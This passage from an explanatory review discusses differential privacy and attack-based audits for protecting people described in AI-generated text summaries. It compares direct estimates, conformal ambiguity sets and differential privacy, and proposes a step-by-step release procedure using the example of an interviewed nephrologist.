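Google has used the system to analyse 2.1 million real Gemini conversations about making and editing images. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) report a total ε of at most 0.04 for the aggregate statistics, which is very strict. They also dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. The guarantee protects individual conversations, so a person with 50 of them in the data would have a limit of about ε = 2.

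### Private rewriting of a single text

Some methods try to give a formal privacy guarantee for a single document. *DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) first tags the document's sensitive words. As a model paraphrases the document, the method calculates the probabilities for each next word with and without the tagged words, and keeps the final probabilities close to those calculated without them.

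They tested this on human-written court records at ε values from 16 to 66. Even at 16, the formula allows the odds to change by a factor of about nine million, so the evidence for protection has to come from attacks. An attacker who had to choose the hidden detail from five options was right 63% of the time after an ordinary paraphrase and 26% to 29% after the private one. But just removing the tagged words before paraphrasing lowered the attacker's accuracy to 28%, so the removal probably accounts for most of the protection. The guarantee also doesn't cover anything the tagger misses, such as a passing mention of a school exam in the nephrologist's interview.

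Other work on rewriting single texts uses much larger values of ε. *Aligning Language Models for Differentially Private Text Generation* (2026) reports results at ε = 250, 750 and 1,500, and *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (2026) goes up to 2,500. At 250, the permitted factor is a number with 109 digits. Researchers who use such values have to measure leakage by attacking the output. In *Empirical Calibration and Metric Differential Privacy in Language Models*, Faustini, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) found that attacks that guess whether a text was in the training data reveal little about how much protection a given ε provides for language models, while attacks that try to reconstruct the text reveal more.

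### Testing the guarantee with attacks

*Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods of generating synthetic text, including EPSVec. The source texts were hospital discharge summaries, posts about drug side effects, financial news and European laws. An attacker who saw the synthetic texts tried to tell whether a particular unusual text was among the sources.

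When a model trained on the sources without privacy protection, the best attacks on three of the four collections found 34% to 61% of the included texts while wrongly flagging at most 5% of the others. With differential privacy, these attacks found at most 18%. Sun and colleagues conclude that differential privacy removes most of the leakage but that some remains at every ε they tried.

The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second is doubtful because the researchers tried 32 ways of scoring each text and reported whichever worked best on the same cases. One reported result is 16% at ε = 0.5. Ignoring δ, the definition allows at most about 14%, even on the looser reading in which swapping one text for another counts as two changes. Either the software didn't deliver its guarantee or luck inflated the figure. Luck is more likely because there were so many scores to choose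 from.

### Comparing the three approaches

The three approaches make different promises, and a publisher can't replace one with another without changing what it knows about the text.

| Approach | What it assumes | What it guarantees | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate, such as a BRANCH count or a privacy rating | The model notices every identifying detail and knows how common each combination is | Nothing about a new text; tests show only how accurate past estimates were | A missed detail, an unusual combination, or a reader who knows more than the model assumed |
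| Conformal ambiguity set | New texts resemble the known ones, the attacker stays the same, and the list includes the true person | The set contains the true person at the chosen rate, on average over texts | A better attacker, a different candidate list, or a change in how the publisher writes or redacts its texts |
| Differential privacy | The code follows the proof, and the unit it protects covers everything one person contributed | One unit's data can change the odds of any output only by a limited factor, whatever the reader knows | A large ε, several records from one person, facts that a household or team shares, or a software error |

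Differential privacy is the only method that protects against readers nobody anticipated, but it is also the least able to describe an individual. A publisher summarizing one interview therefore has to combine weaker evidence about disclosure risk.

### A release procedure

None of the studies above tested a complete release procedure. Their results suggest one like this:

1. List the protected facts and the likely readers. For the nephrologist, the facts are her identity and her treatment for burnout, and the readers include colleagues as well as strangers with a search engine.
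2. Decide whether readers need individual summaries. If common themes are enough, use a differentially private method on the whole collection, and have someone check the value of ε, the unit it protects and the code.
3. If readers do need individual summaries, choose a threshold for the model's score using earlier summaries whose subjects are known, then test it on others.
4. Put each new summary through the score and through attacks by several models. A correct identification or a small ambiguity set blocks release, but a large set doesn't count in favour of it.
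5. Have a person review every summary that passes, starting with those where repeated estimates disagree.
6. Run all the checks again after any edit, and set new thresholds whenever the writing model, its instructions or the attackers change.

Suppose the group has 400 earlier summaries, written by the same model with the same instructions. A model estimates how many people match each one, ignoring the facts the group wants to protect. In half of the summaries, attackers rarely succeed when the estimate is 50 or more, so the group adopts 50 as its threshold. It then tests the threshold on the other half, where 110 summaries pass and attackers identify the subject of one. At 95% confidence, the true identification rate among summaries that pass could be as high as 4.2%, which is below a 9% limit.

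The second half is necessary because a threshold looks better than it is on the texts the group used to choose it. Stricter limits require far more cases, and to show that the rate is below 1%, the group would need 299 passing summaries with no successful attack. The test still works if the model's estimates are wrong by a factor of five, because the group is checking how often attacks succeed when the estimate is above 50, not whether 50 people really match.

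The test does not measure whether readers with inside knowledge could identify someone, so the human reviewer should concentrate on those readers. Someone who works in kidney medicine will notice that only one hospital runs the programme in the summary. The group can also show the nephrologist her own summary before publication and ask who would recognise her. If she says that people on her old ward would recognise her from the move to Brisbane, the group should remove that detail, however good the score was.
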